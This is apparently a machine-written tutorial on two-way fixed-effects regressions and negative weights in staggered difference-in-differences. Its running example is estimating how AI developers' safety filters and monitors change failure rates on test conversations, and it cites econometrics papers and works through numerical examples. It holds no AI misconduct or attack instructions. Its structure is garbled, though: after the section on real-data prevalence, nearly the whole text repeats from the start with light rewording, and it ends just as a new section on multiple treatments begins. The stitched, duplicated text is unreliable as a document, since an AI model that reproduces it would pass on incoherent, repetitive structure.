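# Estimating the separate effects of several AI safety measures from panel data with two-way fixed effects

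## How a fixed-effects regression estimates the effect of one safety measure

Companies that build and release large AI models adopt safety measures one at a time and on different dates. One company adds a filter that screens answers before users see them. Another trains its model to resist known attacks, then adds a monitor for its agents a year later. Many of these companies also test their models and count the failures, such as the number of test conversations out of 1,000 that end with the model giving help it should have refused. People who have to decide which measures to require or pay for want to learn from these records which measures reduced failures, and by how much each did so.

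A two-way fixed-effects (TWFE) regression estimates the effect of a safety measure by combining a comparison over time with a comparison between developers, because either one alone can mislead. If failures at one developer drop after it installs a filter, they might have dropped anyway because its next model was better. If developers with a filter have fewer failures than developers without one, the reason may be that careful companies install filters. Economists have the same problem when they study laws that American states pass in different years. They usually take the change over time in the states that pass the law and subtract the change over the same years in the states that do not. With many states and many dates, they use a TWFE regression to do the subtraction. *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille,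 2021) reports that, of the 100 American Economic Review papers from 2015 to 2019 with the most citations, 26 use a TWFE regression.

The regression estimates a weighted sum of the measure's effects, though users of the method long read it as an average. Some of the weights can be negative, so a measure that helps everywhere can appear harmful. This can happen even when the regression includes only one measure. With several measures, the estimate for one can also include effects of the others, as de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille (2020) show in *Two-way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences Estimators with Several Treatments*.

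### The data and the effect to estimate

The records are panel data, a table with one row for each developer and one column for each period, such as a quarter or a release cycle. Each cell holds two numbers. Yᵢₜ is the outcome at developer i in period t, here the failures per 1,000 test conversations. Dᵢₜ is 1 if the developer has the measure (the "treatment") in that period and 0 if it does not. In the simplest pattern, called staggered adoption, every developer starts without the measure, and those that adopt it do so on different dates and keep it.

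Yᵢₜ(1) is the failure rate that developer i would have in period t with the measure, and Yᵢₜ(0) is the rate it would have without it. The data never contain both of these potential outcomes for the same cell. The effect of the measure in that cell is their difference, τᵢₜ = Yᵢₜ(1) − Yᵢₜ(0), which is negative when the measure reduces failures.

The effect τᵢₜ can be heterogeneous, meaning that it differs between cells. *Comparative Evaluation of Difference in Differences Methods for Staggered Adoption Interventions* (Ulloa-Pérez, Bair and colleagues, 2025) describes a health insurer in Hawaii that introduced a new way of paying primary-care doctors in stages between 2016 and 2019. The effect in a provider's first year could well differ from the effect in its second. The providers that joined in 2016 were also more often urban than those that joined in 2017, and the scheme might work differently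 in a city. A filter on a model's answers could also have an effect that varies over time and between companies. The effect may grow as engineers tune the filter or shrink as users find ways round it, and it may be larger for a company whose model was weak to begin with.

If effects vary, summarizing them in a single number requires choosing which average to use. The usual choice is the average effect on the treated (ATT), which is the mean of τᵢₜ over the cells that have the measure, with any other measures left as they are. The ATT describes the measure's effect where developers used it, but not the effect it would have at a developer that never adopted it.

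### Difference-in-differences

Take two developers and two periods. The first developer adopts the measure in period 2, and its failures fall from 30 per 1,000 to 22. The second never adopts, and its failures fall from 25 to 23. A before-and-after comparison at the adopter gives −8. A side-by-side comparison in period 2 gives −1. The difference-in-differences estimate subtracts one change from the other:

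(22 − 30) − (23 − 25) = −8 + 2 = −6.

The −6 is an unbiased estimate of the measure's effect at the adopter in period 2 if parallel trends, the main assumption, holds. Under parallel trends, expected failures would have changed by the same amount at both developers without the measure. The adopter's change of −8 combines the measure's effect with the background change that would have happened anyway. The second developer's change of −2 contains only background change. If the two background changes are equal in expectation, subtracting −2 from −8 removes them on average and leaves the effect. The starting levels, 30 and 25, do not need to be similar.

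That assumption is easy to violate. *Harvesting Differences-in-Differences and Event-Study Evidence* (Abadie, Angrist and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of divorce law, where the assumption rules out states changing the law because their own divorce rate has been climbing. A developer that buys a filter after one bad quarter violates it in the same way. Part of the next quarter's fall is a return to normal, but the subtraction includes that part in the filter's estimated effect.

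Parallel trends also depends on the scale of the outcome. Abadie and colleagues stress that if the logarithms of two outcomes move in parallel, the outcomes themselves in general do not. The second developer's fall from 25 to 23 is a fall of two failures, or 8 percent. If the first developer's count would also have fallen by two without the measure, the effect is −6. If it would have fallen by 8 percent, to 27.6, the effect is −5.6. The gap is small here because the background change is small, but it grows when failure rates are dropping fast everywhere.

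Researchers usually check whether the developers' outcomes moved in parallel before adoption. This is useful evidence, but the parallel-trends assumption extends to the periods after adoption, which the check can't test. The method also assumes that the measure has no effect before its adoption date. If engineers start cleaning up a model in the quarter before a monitor goes live, the "before" figure already includes some of the monitor's effect.

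### The regression and its weights

With a dozen developers and half a dozen adoption dates there are a great many pairs one could subtract. The TWFE regression handles them all at once by fitting this equation to the whole table:

Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + λₜ + β Dᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

Each developer has its own constant αᵢ, which captures lasting differences between companies. Each period has its own constant λₜ, which captures changes common to all of them, such as a general improvement in models. These constants are the two-way fixed effects. The error term εᵢₜ is whatever the rest of the equation does not fit. Least squares chooses the constants and β together to minimize the sum of the squared errors. With the two developers and two periods above, β is exactly −6, the same as the difference-in-differences estimate. This match is why researchers long took the regression to be a general form of difference-in-differences.

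However, the equation has only one β, so researchers who use it assume, usually without meaning to, that the measure has the same effect at every developer in every period. *Revisiting Event Study Designs* (Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess, 2021) traces the problem to researchers not specifying which average of the varying effects they want, so that the regression determines which one they get.

It is possible to work out exactly which. According to the Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem, a standard result about least squares, one can get β in two stages. First regress the adoption indicator Dᵢₜ on the developer and period indicators alone, and keep the residual rᵢₜ. The residual is the part of adoption that a developer's overall tendency to have the measure, and the measure's overall spread in that period, do not predict. Then

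β = Σ rᵢₜYᵢₜ / Σ rᵢₜ²,

where both sums run over all the cells. In a table with no gaps, and with every cell counting equally, the residual needs only some averages:

rᵢₜ = Dᵢₜ − (developer i's average of D) − (period t's average of D) + (overall average of D).

Now put the potential outcomes into the formula for β. In every cell the outcome equals Yᵢₜ(0), plus τᵢₜ if the developer has the measure. Under parallel trends the expected Yᵢₜ(0) is a developer constant plus a period constant. The residuals sum to zero along each row of the table and down each column, so both constants drop out of the top of the fraction, and only the effects remain there, each multiplied by its residual. The bottom of the fraction simplifies as well, because Σ rᵢₜ² equals the sum of the residuals over the cells that have the measure. So, in expectation,

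β = Σ wᵢₜτᵢₜ, with wᵢₜ = rᵢₜ / (sum of the residuals over the cells with the measure),

and the sum now runs only over the cells that have the measure.

The wᵢₜ are the coefficient's own weights, the weights it puts on the effects of its own measure. They sum to one by construction, but they can be unequal, and some can be negative. For β to be the ATT in general, they would have to be equal. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille prove this as the main theorem of *Two-way fixed effects estimators with heterogeneous treatment effects* (2018, revised 2020). The theorem covers any pattern of adoption, including measures that developers drop and take up again. Since the weights depend only on which developers had the measure in which periods, an analyst can compute them before seeing any failure rates.

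### Three reductions and a coefficient of +1

Suppose two developers, P and Q, would each have 20 failures per 1,000 test conversations in all three periods without a given safety measure, so parallel trends holds exactly. P adopts the measure in period 2 and records 20, 19 and 14 failures per 1,000 over the three periods. Q adopts it in period 3 and records 20, 20 and 18. The measure's effects are therefore −1 at P in period 2, −6 at P in period 3 and −2 at Q in period 3. All three are reductions, and their mean, −3, is the average treatment effect on the treated (ATT).

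P has the measure in two of the three periods and Q in one, so their averages of D are 2/3 and 1/3. The averages for the three periods are 0, 1/2 and 1, and the overall average is 1/2. The residual for P in period 2 is 1 − 2/3 − 1/2 + 1/2 = 1/3. For P in period 3 it is 1 − 2/3 − 1 + 1/2 = −1/6, and for Q in period 3 it is 1 − 1/3 − 1 + 1/2 = 1/6. Dividing each residual by their sum, 1/3, gives the own weights.

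| Cell | Failures per 1,000 | Has the measure | Residual | Residual ÷ 1/3 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, period 1 | 20 | no | −1/6 | −1/2 | |
| P, period 2 | 19 | yes | 1/3 | 1 | −1 |
| P, period 3 | 14 | yes | −1/6 | −1/2 | −6 |
| Q, period 1 | 20 | no | 1/6 | 1/2 | |
| Q, period 2 | 20 | no | −1/3 | −1 | |
| Q, period 3 | 18 | yes | 1/6 | 1/2 | −2 |

The coefficient is the weighted sum of the three effects:

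1 × (−1) − 1/2 × (−6) + 1/2 × (−2) = −1 + 3 − 1 = +1.

Multiplying each of the six failure rates by its entry in the fifth column and adding the results gives the same answer: −10 + 19 − 7 + 10 − 20 + 9 = +1. An analyst who ran this regression would report that the measure adds one failure per 1,000 conversations, even though it reduced failures every time anyone used it. The example has no chance variation, so running a million test conversations per cell would not change the +1.

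This adoption pattern is a standard example in the literature. Borusyak and colleagues use it to derive the weights 1, 1/2 and −1/2. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille assume effects of 1, 1 and 4 and get a coefficient of −1/2, so the sign is again reversed, this time from positive to negative.

### Why the early adopter makes a bad control

In this table, β is the simple average of two difference-in-differences estimates. One compares the change at P with the change at Q between periods 1 and 2, when P adopts the measure and Q still doesn't have it. The result is (19 − 20) − (20 − 20) = −1, which is the correct effect at P in period 2.

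The other comparison is between Q and P from period 2 to period 3, when Q adopts the measure. P serves as the control because it has the measure in both periods, so its indicator does not change. But P's failures fall from 19 to 14 because the measure is still taking effect there. The estimate is (18 − 20) − (14 − 19) = −2 + 5 = +3, so adopting the measure appears to have added three failures in Q. Subtracting P's change is meant to remove the background trend, but there was no background trend here, and the five-failure drop it removed was the measure's own effect in P. Averaging this +3 with the −1 from the first comparison gives +1.

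The same mistake appears in the period constants. Those fitted by least squares fall by one between periods 1 and 2 and by another four between periods 2 and 3, although nothing would have changed at either developer without the measure. The constants absorb most of P's improvement as an industry-wide trend that never existed, which leaves a small positive estimate of β.

Borusyak and colleagues call comparisons of the second kind "forbidden". If effects were constant, these comparisons would be valid and would even make the estimate more precise. Goodman-Bacon (2021), in *Difference-in-differences with variation in treatment timing*, proved more generally that the TWFE coefficient is a weighted average of all the two-group, two-period comparisons in the data, and that interpreting it causally requires effects that stay constant over time as well as parallel trends. Borusyak and colleagues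 credit the discovery of negative weights to a 2015 supplement by de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille. Borusyak and Jaravel found these weights independently in an early version of their own paper and explained them by the forbidden comparisons.

In the weight formula, a cell's residual falls as its developer's average of D or its period's average of D rises. Negative weights therefore go to developers that adopted early, in the late periods when most others have adopted too. For P in period 3, the regression of adoption on the two sets of indicators predicts a value of 2/3 + 1 − 1/2 = 7/6. The actual value cannot exceed 1, so the residual is negative. These cells contain the long-run effects, which a regulator would most want to count if a safety measure takes time to work.

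The direction of the coefficient's error depends on whether effects grow or fade. P's effect grew, and the coefficient did not show it. Suppose instead that P's effect had been −6 at first and −1 a period later, because users had learned to get round the filter. P would record 20, 14, 19, and the coefficient would be −6 + 1/2 − 1 = −6.5, a bigger reduction than the measure produced in any period. Borusyak and colleagues found a real case of this when they reanalyzed a study of how quickly American households spent their tax rebates. The spending response faded within weeks. The original regression overstated it by putting a large weight on the first week and negative weights on some later ones. Borusyak and colleagues' own estimates of spending over the first quarter are about half as large as the usual benchmarks.

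### When negative weights do no harm, and when they do not arise

If the effect is the same in every cell, any set of weights returns that effect, because the weights sum to one. For example, if all three effects are −3, P and Q give −3 + 3/2 − 3/2 = −3.

In a staggered design, a weaker condition is enough to make the coefficient a proper average of the developers' effects, though not necessarily the ATT. The effect can differ between developers as long as it stays constant over time at each one. For example, if the effect is −4 at P in both periods and −2 at Q, the forbidden comparison introduces no error, because P's effect does not change while P serves as the control. The coefficient is −4 + 2 − 1 = −3, halfway between the two effects, whereas the ATT is −10/3 because P has two treated cells and Q has one. The coefficient is no longer guaranteed to be a proper average if developers also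 drop the measure or adopt it at different strengths.

The coefficient is also right on average if the weights are uncorrelated with the effects. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille consider this often implausible, because the groups that have had the policy longest get the lowest weights and may well gain the most from it. They tested this condition in the two published studies they re-examined and rejected it in both.

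No weights are negative when there is only one measure, all adopters adopt it on the same date, and some developers never adopt it. Every cell with the measure then gets the same weight, and the coefficient estimates the ATT however much the effects vary. If P had been the only adopter, and the other developer had stayed at 20 throughout, the coefficient would have been (−1 − 6)/2 = −3.5, which is P's average effect.

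When developers adopt the measure at different dates, including developers that never adopt it still helps to avoid negative weights. Borusyak and colleagues give an exact rule for a table without gaps, based on two counts. The first is the number of never-adopters' cells before anyone adopted. The second is the number of cells, from the first adoption onward, in which later adopters were still without the measure. No weight is negative if and only if the first count is at least as large as the second. The next table adds never-adopters, each with 20 failures in every period, to P and Q.

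| Never-adopters added | Weight on P, period 2 | Weight on P, period 3 | Weight on Q, period 3 | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | −1/2 | 1/2 | +1 |
| one | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | −1.5 |
| two | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | −2 |
| very many | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | −2.75 |

Adding one never-adopter removes the negative weight and gives the coefficient the right sign. But the largest effect then has a weight of exactly zero, and the coefficient is half the ATT of −3. Even with many never-adopters, the coefficient does not quite equal the ATT, because Q's single cell still counts about twice as much as either of P's. When no weight is negative and all the effects share a sign, the coefficient must have that sign too, but its size can still be well off.

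When a measure becomes standard in an industry, so that every developer eventually adopts it but not all on the same date, the table is certain to contain a negative weight. In the last period every developer has the measure, so the period's average of D is 1 and the residual is the overall average of D minus the developer's own average. This is negative for any developer that has had the measure longer than average. Adding periods from before the first adoption does not change this.

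An analyst can drop the late periods, as Jakiela (2021) suggests in *Simple Diagnostics for Two-Way Fixed Effects*. Dropping period 3 from the table for P and Q leaves one valid comparison and a coefficient of −1. The sign is right, but the estimate covers only the first period after adoption and omits the six failures that P avoided later. Newer estimators exclude the forbidden comparisons, but they cannot estimate P's effect in period 3 without restricting how effects may vary. Both developers have the measure by then, so no valid control is left, as Borusyak and colleagues point out for this pattern of adoption. The newer estimators that Ulloa-Pérez and colleagues tested also tended to perform poorly when the number of clusters was small.

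### How much this matters in real data

Negative weights are common in published work. Jakiela computed the weights for a study of the abolition of primary school fees, country by country, in Africa, and about 26 percent of the country-years with free schooling had a negative weight.

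## How a fixed-effects regression estimates the effect of one safety measure

AI developers, the companies that build and release large AI models, adopt safety measures one at a time and on different dates. For example, one company adds a filter that screens answers before users see them, while another trains its model against known attacks and adds a monitor for its agents a year later. Many developers also test their models and count failures, such as the number of test conversations out of 1,000 in which the model gives help it should have refused. Anyone deciding which measures to require or pay for would like to use these records to learn which ones reduced failures and by how much.

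A two-way fixed-effects (TWFE) regression estimates the effect of a safety measure, such as a filter, by combining two comparisons, because either could mislead on its own. Failures at one developer might fall after it installs a filter only because its next model is better, and developers with a filter might have fewer failures than those without because careful companies are more likely to install one. Economists have the same difficulty with laws that American states pass in different years. They usually take the change over time in the states that pass the law and subtract the change over the same years in the states that do not. With many states and many dates, they do this with a TWFE regression. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille (2021), in *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, found that 26 of the 100 most cited papers that the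 American Economic Review published from 2015 to 2019 estimate a TWFE regression.

The regression's estimate is a weighted sum of the measure's effects. Users of the method long read it as an average, but some of the weights can be negative, so a measure that helps everywhere can appear harmful. This can happen even when the regression contains only one measure. *Two-way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences Estimators with Several Treatments* (de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille, 2020) shows that when the regression contains several measures, the estimate for one can also absorb effects of the others.

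### The data and the effect to estimate

The records are panel data, which form a table with one row for each developer and one column for each period, such as a quarter or a release cycle. Each cell holds two numbers. Yᵢₜ is the outcome at developer i in period t, here the failures per 1,000 test conversations. Dᵢₜ is 1 if the developer has the measure in that period and 0 if it does not. Econometricians call the measure a treatment. In the simplest pattern, called staggered adoption, every developer starts without the measure, and those that adopt it do so on different dates and then keep it.

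The effect of the measure in each cell is defined by two potential outcomes, and the data never contain both. Yᵢₜ(1) is the failure rate that developer i would have in period t with the measure, and Yᵢₜ(0) is the rate it would have without it. The effect is their difference, τᵢₜ = Yᵢₜ(1) − Yᵢₜ(0), so a negative value means that the measure lowers the failure rate.

The effect τᵢₜ can differ between cells, in which case it is called heterogeneous. Ulloa-Pérez, Bair and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Evaluation of Difference in Differences Methods for Staggered Adoption Interventions*, describe a health insurer in Hawaii that introduced a new way of paying for primary care in stages between 2016 and 2019. The effect in the first year could well differ from the effect in the second. The providers that joined in 2016 were more often urban than those that joined in 2017, and the scheme might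 work differently in a city. If the safety measure is a filter on a model's answers, its effect could also vary over time and between companies. The effect may grow as engineers tune the filter or shrink as users find ways round it, and it may be larger for a company whose model was weak to begin with.

If effects vary, a single number has to be some average of them. The usual choice is the average effect on the treated (ATT), which is the mean of τᵢₜ over the cells that have the measure, with any other measures left as they are. The ATT describes the measure's effect where developers used it, but does not estimate the effect it would have at a developer that never adopted it.

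### Difference-in-differences

Take two developers and two periods. The first developer adopts the measure in period 2, and its failures fall from 30 per 1,000 to 22. The second never adopts, and its failures fall from 25 to 23. A before-and-after comparison at the adopter gives −8. A side-by-side comparison in period 2 gives −1. The difference-in-differences estimate subtracts one change from the other:

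(22 − 30) − (23 − 25) = −8 + 2 = −6.

The −6 is an unbiased estimate of the measure's effect at the adopter in period 2 under one main assumption, parallel trends. This means that without the measure, expected failures would have changed by the same amount at both developers. The adopter's change of −8 combines the effect of the measure with a background change that would have happened anyway. The second developer's −2 is only background change. If the two background changes are equal in expectation, the subtraction removes them and leaves the effect. The starting levels, 30 and 25, can differ by any amount.

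That assumption is easily violated. Abadie, Angrist and colleagues (2025) explain in *Harvesting Differences-in-Differences and Event-Study Evidence* that, for divorce law, it fails if states change the law because their own divorce rate has been climbing. A developer that buys a filter after one bad quarter violates it in the same way. Part of the next quarter's improvement is a return to normal, but the subtraction includes that part in the filter's estimated effect.

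The parallel-trends assumption also depends on the scale of the outcome. Abadie and colleagues emphasize that when the logarithms of two outcomes move in parallel, the outcomes themselves generally do not. The second developer's fall from 25 to 23 is a drop of two failures, or 8 percent. If the first developer would also have dropped by two failures without the measure, the measure's effect is −6. If it would instead have dropped by 8 percent, to 27.6, the effect is −5.6. These estimates are close because the background change is small, and they differ more when failure rates are falling fast everywhere.

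Researchers usually check whether the developers' outcomes moved in parallel before adoption. This is useful evidence, but it can't confirm that the outcomes would have kept moving in parallel afterward without the measure, which the method also assumes. The method further assumes that the measure has no effect before its adoption date. If engineers start cleaning up a model in the quarter before a monitor goes live, the "before" figure already includes some of the effect.

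### The regression and its weights

With a dozen developers and half a dozen adoption dates there are a great many pairs one could subtract. The TWFE regression handles them all at once by fitting this equation to the whole table:

Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + λₜ + β Dᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

Each developer has a constant αᵢ, which absorbs lasting differences between developers. Each period has a constant λₜ, which absorbs changes common to all developers, such as a general improvement in models. These constants are the two-way fixed effects. The error term εᵢₜ is whatever the rest of the equation does not fit. Least squares chooses the constants and β together to minimize the sum of squared errors. With the two developers and two periods above, β is exactly −6, which is why researchers long assumed the regression was a general form of difference-in-differences.

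The equation has only one β, however, so a researcher who uses it assumes, usually without meaning to, that the measure has the same effect at every developer in every period. In *Revisiting Event Study Designs*, Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess (2021) trace the problem to this step, where the researcher never specifies which average of the varying effects to estimate and has to accept whichever one the regression produces.

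It is possible to work out exactly which. According to the Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem, a standard result about least squares, one can get β in two stages. First regress the adoption indicator Dᵢₜ on the developer and period indicators alone, and keep the residual rᵢₜ. The residual is the part of adoption that a developer's overall tendency to have the measure, and the measure's overall spread in that period, do not predict. Then

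β = Σ rᵢₜYᵢₜ / Σ rᵢₜ²,

where both sums run over all the cells. In a table with no gaps, and with every cell counting equally, the residual needs only some averages:

rᵢₜ = Dᵢₜ − (developer i's average of D) − (period t's average of D) + (overall average of D).

Now put the potential outcomes into the formula for β. In every cell the outcome equals Yᵢₜ(0), plus τᵢₜ if the developer has the measure. Under parallel trends the expected Yᵢₜ(0) is a developer constant plus a period constant. The residuals sum to zero along each row of the table and down each column, so both constants drop out of the top of the fraction, and only the effects remain there, each multiplied by its residual. The bottom of the fraction simplifies as well, because Σ rᵢₜ² equals the sum of the residuals over the cells that have the measure. So, in expectation,

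β = Σ wᵢₜτᵢₜ, with wᵢₜ = rᵢₜ / (sum of the residuals over the cells with the measure),

and the sum now runs only over the cells that have the measure.

The wᵢₜ are the coefficient's own weights, the weights it puts on the effects of its own measure. They sum to one by construction, but they can be unequal, and some can be zero or negative. They would have to be equal for β to be the ATT in general. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille prove this as the main theorem of *Two-way fixed effects estimators with heterogeneous treatment effects* (2018, revised 2020). The theorem covers any pattern of adoption, including policies that places drop and take up again. Since the weights depend only on who had the measure when, an analyst can compute them before seeing any failure rates.

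### Three reductions and a coefficient of +1

Suppose two developers, P and Q, would each have 20 failures per 1,000 test conversations in all three periods if they did nothing, so parallel trends holds exactly. P adopts a measure in period 2 and records 20, 19 and 14 failures per 1,000 in the three periods. Q adopts it in period 3 and records 20, 20 and 18. The measure therefore reduces failures per 1,000 by 1 at P in period 2, by 6 at P in period 3 and by 2 at Q in period 3. The ATT is the mean of these three effects, −3.

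P has the measure in two of the three periods and Q in one, so their averages of D are 2/3 and 1/3. The period averages are 0, 1/2 and 1, and the overall average is 1/2. The residual is 1 − 2/3 − 1/2 + 1/2 = 1/3 for P in period 2, 1 − 2/3 − 1 + 1/2 = −1/6 for P in period 3, and 1 − 1/3 − 1 + 1/2 = 1/6 for Q in period 3. Dividing each residual by their sum, 1/3, gives the own weights.

| Cell | Failures per 1,000 | Has the measure | Residual | Residual ÷ 1/3 | Effect |
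|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, period 1 | 20 | no | −1/6 | −1/2 | |
| P, period 2 | 19 | yes | 1/3 | 1 | −1 |
| P, period 3 | 14 | yes | −1/6 | −1/2 | −6 |
| Q, period 1 | 20 | no | 1/6 | 1/2 | |
| Q, period 2 | 20 | no | −1/3 | −1 | |
| Q, period 3 | 18 | yes | 1/6 | 1/2 | −2 |

The coefficient is the weighted sum of the three effects:

1 × (−1) − 1/2 × (−6) + 1/2 × (−2) = −1 + 3 − 1 = +1.

Multiplying each of the six failure rates by its entry in the fifth column and adding the products gives the same answer: −10 + 19 − 7 + 10 − 20 + 9 = +1. An analyst who ran this regression would report that the measure adds one failure per 1,000 conversations, even though it removed failures every time anyone used it. The example has no chance variation, so running a million test conversations per cell would still give +1.

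This adoption pattern is a standard example in the literature. Borusyak and colleagues use it to derive the weights 1, 1/2 and −1/2. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille assume effects of 1, 1 and 4 and get a coefficient of −1/2. The coefficient again has the opposite sign to the effects, but here the effects are positive and the coefficient is negative.

### Why the early adopter makes a bad control

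In this small table, β is the simple average of two difference-in-differences estimates. One compares P with Q between periods 1 and 2, when P adopts the measure and Q still doesn't have it: (19 − 20) − (20 − 20) = −1. This correctly estimates the effect at P in period 2.

The other comparison is between Q and P from period 2 to period 3, when Q adopts the measure. P serves as the control because it has the measure in both periods, so its indicator does not change. But P's failures fall from 19 to 14 because the measure is still taking hold there. The estimate is (18 − 20) − (14 − 19) = −2 + 5 = +3. Q's failures fell by two and P's by five, so adopting the measure appears to have added three failures at Q. Subtracting P's change is meant to remove the background trend. There is no background trend in this case, so the subtraction instead removes the measure's own effect on P, a reduction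 of five failures. The average of the two estimates, −1 and +3, is +1.

The same mistake appears in the fitted constants. The least-squares estimates of the period constants fall by one between periods 1 and 2 and by another four between periods 2 and 3, although nothing would have changed at either developer without the measure. The regression wrongly attributes most of P's improvement to an industry-wide trend.

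Borusyak and colleagues call comparisons of the second kind "forbidden". If effects were constant, these comparisons would be valid and would even make the estimate more precise. Goodman-Bacon (2021), in *Difference-in-differences with variation in treatment timing*, proved the general result that the TWFE coefficient is a weighted average of all the two-group, two-period comparisons in the data, and that interpreting it causally requires both parallel trends and effects that stay constant over time. Borusyak and colleagues credit a 2015 supplement by de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille with first identifying the negative weights. Borusyak and Jaravel found them independently in an early version of their own paper and explained that they result from the forbidden comparisons.

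In the weight formula, a cell's residual falls as its developer's average of D or its period's average of D rises. Negative weights therefore occur for developers that adopted early, in the late periods when most others have adopted too. For P in period 3, the regression of adoption on the two sets of indicators predicts 2/3 + 1 − 1/2 = 7/6. The actual value cannot exceed 1, so the residual is negative. These cells contain the long-run effects, which a regulator would most want to count when a safety measure takes time to work.

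The direction of the coefficient's error depends on whether effects grow or fade. P's effect grew, and this did not show in the coefficient. Suppose instead that P's effect had been −6 at first and −1 a period later, because users had learned to get round the filter. P would record 20, 14, 19, and the coefficient would be −6 + 1/2 − 1 = −6.5, a larger reduction than the measure produced in any period. Borusyak and colleagues found a real case of fading effects when they reanalysed a study of how quickly American households spent their tax rebates. The spending response died away within weeks. The original regression overstated the response because it put a large weight on the first week and negative weights on some later ones. Their own estimates of spending over the first quarter are about half as large as the usual benchmarks.

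### When negative weights do no harm, and when they do not arise

If the effect is the same in every cell, the estimate equals that effect whatever the individual weights are, because the weights sum to one. For example, with three effects of −3, P and Q give −3 + 3/2 − 3/2 = −3.

In a staggered design, the coefficient is a proper average of the developers' effects if each developer's effect stays constant over time, even if the effect differs between developers. Suppose the effect is −4 at P in both periods and −2 at Q. The forbidden comparison then doesn't distort the average, because P's effect doesn't change while P serves as the control. The coefficient is −4 + 2 − 1 = −3, halfway between the two developers' effects. It still differs from the ATT, which is −10/3 because P has two treated cells and Q has one. This result may not hold if developers also drop the measure or adopt it at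 different strengths.

The coefficient is also right on average if the weights are uncorrelated with the effects. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille think this condition is often implausible, because the groups with the lowest weights have had the policy longest and may well gain the most from it. A test rejected the condition in both published studies they re-examined.

No weights are negative in a table with one measure, one adoption date shared by all adopters, and some developers that never adopt. In such a table, every cell with the measure gets the same weight, so the coefficient estimates the ATT however much the effects vary. If P had been the only adopter and had been compared with a developer that stayed at 20 throughout, the coefficient would have been (−1 − 6)/2 = −3.5, which is P's average effect.

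When developers adopt a measure at different dates, including developers that never adopt it still helps avoid negative weights. Borusyak and colleagues give a rule for a table without gaps, based on two counts. The first is the number of never-adopters' cells before anyone adopted. The second is the number of later adopters' cells, from the first adoption onward, in which they were still without the measure. No weight is negative if and only if the first count is at least as large as the second. The next table adds never-adopters, each with 20 failures in every period, to P and Q.

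| Never-adopters added | Weight on P, period 2 | Weight on P, period 3 | Weight on Q, period 3 | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | −1/2 | 1/2 | +1 |
| one | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | −1.5 |
| two | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | −2 |
| very many | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | −2.75 |

Adding a single never-adopter removes the negative weight and gives the coefficient the correct sign. But the largest effect then has zero weight, and the coefficient is half the ATT of −3. Even with many never-adopters, the coefficient still differs slightly from the ATT, because Q's single cell gets twice the weight of each of P's cells. When no weights are negative, the coefficient has the correct sign if all the effects have the same sign, but its size can still be far from the ATT.

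The opposite case, in which every developer eventually adopts the measure, matters more for a measure that becomes standard in an industry. Unless they all adopt on the same date, the table is certain to contain a negative weight. In the last period every developer has the measure, so the period's average of D is 1, and the residual equals the overall average minus the developer's own average. This is negative for any developer that has had the measure longer than average. Adding periods from before the first adoption does not change this.

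An analyst can drop the late periods, as Jakiela (2021) suggests in *Simple Diagnostics for Two-Way Fixed Effects*. Dropping period 3 from the table for P and Q leaves one valid comparison and a coefficient of −1. The sign is right, but the estimate covers only the first period after adoption and omits the six failures per 1,000 that P avoided later. Newer estimators leave out the forbidden comparisons, but they cannot recover P's effect in period 3 without restricting how effects may vary. Both developers have the measure by then, so, as Borusyak and colleagues point out for this pattern of adoption, no valid control is left. The newer estimators that Ulloa-Pérez and colleagues tested also tended to perform poorly when there were few clusters.

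### How much this matters in real data

Real applications can have many negative weights. Jakiela computed the weights for the abolition of primary school fees across countries and years, and found that about 26 percent of the country-years without fees had a negative weight. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille report a more extreme case, a study of American counties that regressed changes in voter turnout on changes in the number of local newspapers. This regression is closely related to the TWFE regression. Its coefficient combined 10,077 effects, 4,605 of them with negative weights, and the negative weights summed to −1.43. Negative weights are more likely in that study than for a measure that a developer either has or lacks, because the number of newspapers in a county takes many values and can fall as well as rise.

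Abadie and colleagues are less worried, judging from two applications that varying effects are unlikely to cause serious problems for such studies in practice. One application is the spread of unilateral divorce, which lets one spouse end a marriage without the other's consent. The simple regression gives an effect of −0.22 divorces per 1,000 people, with a standard error of 0.16, which suggests the reform had little or no effect. Estimates by year since the reform show a rise of about 0.3 in the first seven years and a long-run fall of about 0.4. The single coefficient is close to the average of these yearly estimates, but it doesn't show the early rise and later fall.

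These two applications are reassuring only for data with a similar structure. In the first, about 40 percent of the states never reformed during the sample period, and the records begin eleven years before the first reform. Negative weights tend to disappear in such data. The second, on the arrival of the potato in the Old World, uses a single date for every country, so it avoids the problems of staggered adoption. A panel of eight AI developers that all adopt the same filter at different times within two years would have neither a group that never adopts nor a single adoption date.

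An analyst can compute the weights directly with software that de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille describe. They also propose calculating the smallest standard deviation of effects at which the coefficient could take its value while the true ATT was zero. To calculate it, the analyst rescales the weights to average one, then divides the absolute value of the coefficient by the standard deviation of the rescaled weights. For P and Q, the rescaled weights are 3, −1.5 and 1.5, with a standard deviation of 1.87, so the result is 1/1.87, or about 0.53 failures per 1,000 conversations. If the effects have a standard deviation at least that large, the coefficient of +1 is not enough to infer even the sign of the ATT. The actual effects, −1, −6 and −2, have a standard deviation of about 2.2.

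## How the other measures enter the coefficient when several are adopted

AI developers usually run several safety measures at once, so an analyst would normally estimate their separate effects by including an indicator for each in the same regression. Economists often do this with laws. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille found more than one treatment in 18 percent of the two-way fixed effects papers that the American Economic Review published from 2010 to 2012. A typical regression has one indicator for medical marijuana laws and another for recreational marijuana laws, and the analyst hopes that each coefficient shows the effect of one kind of law with the other held fixed.

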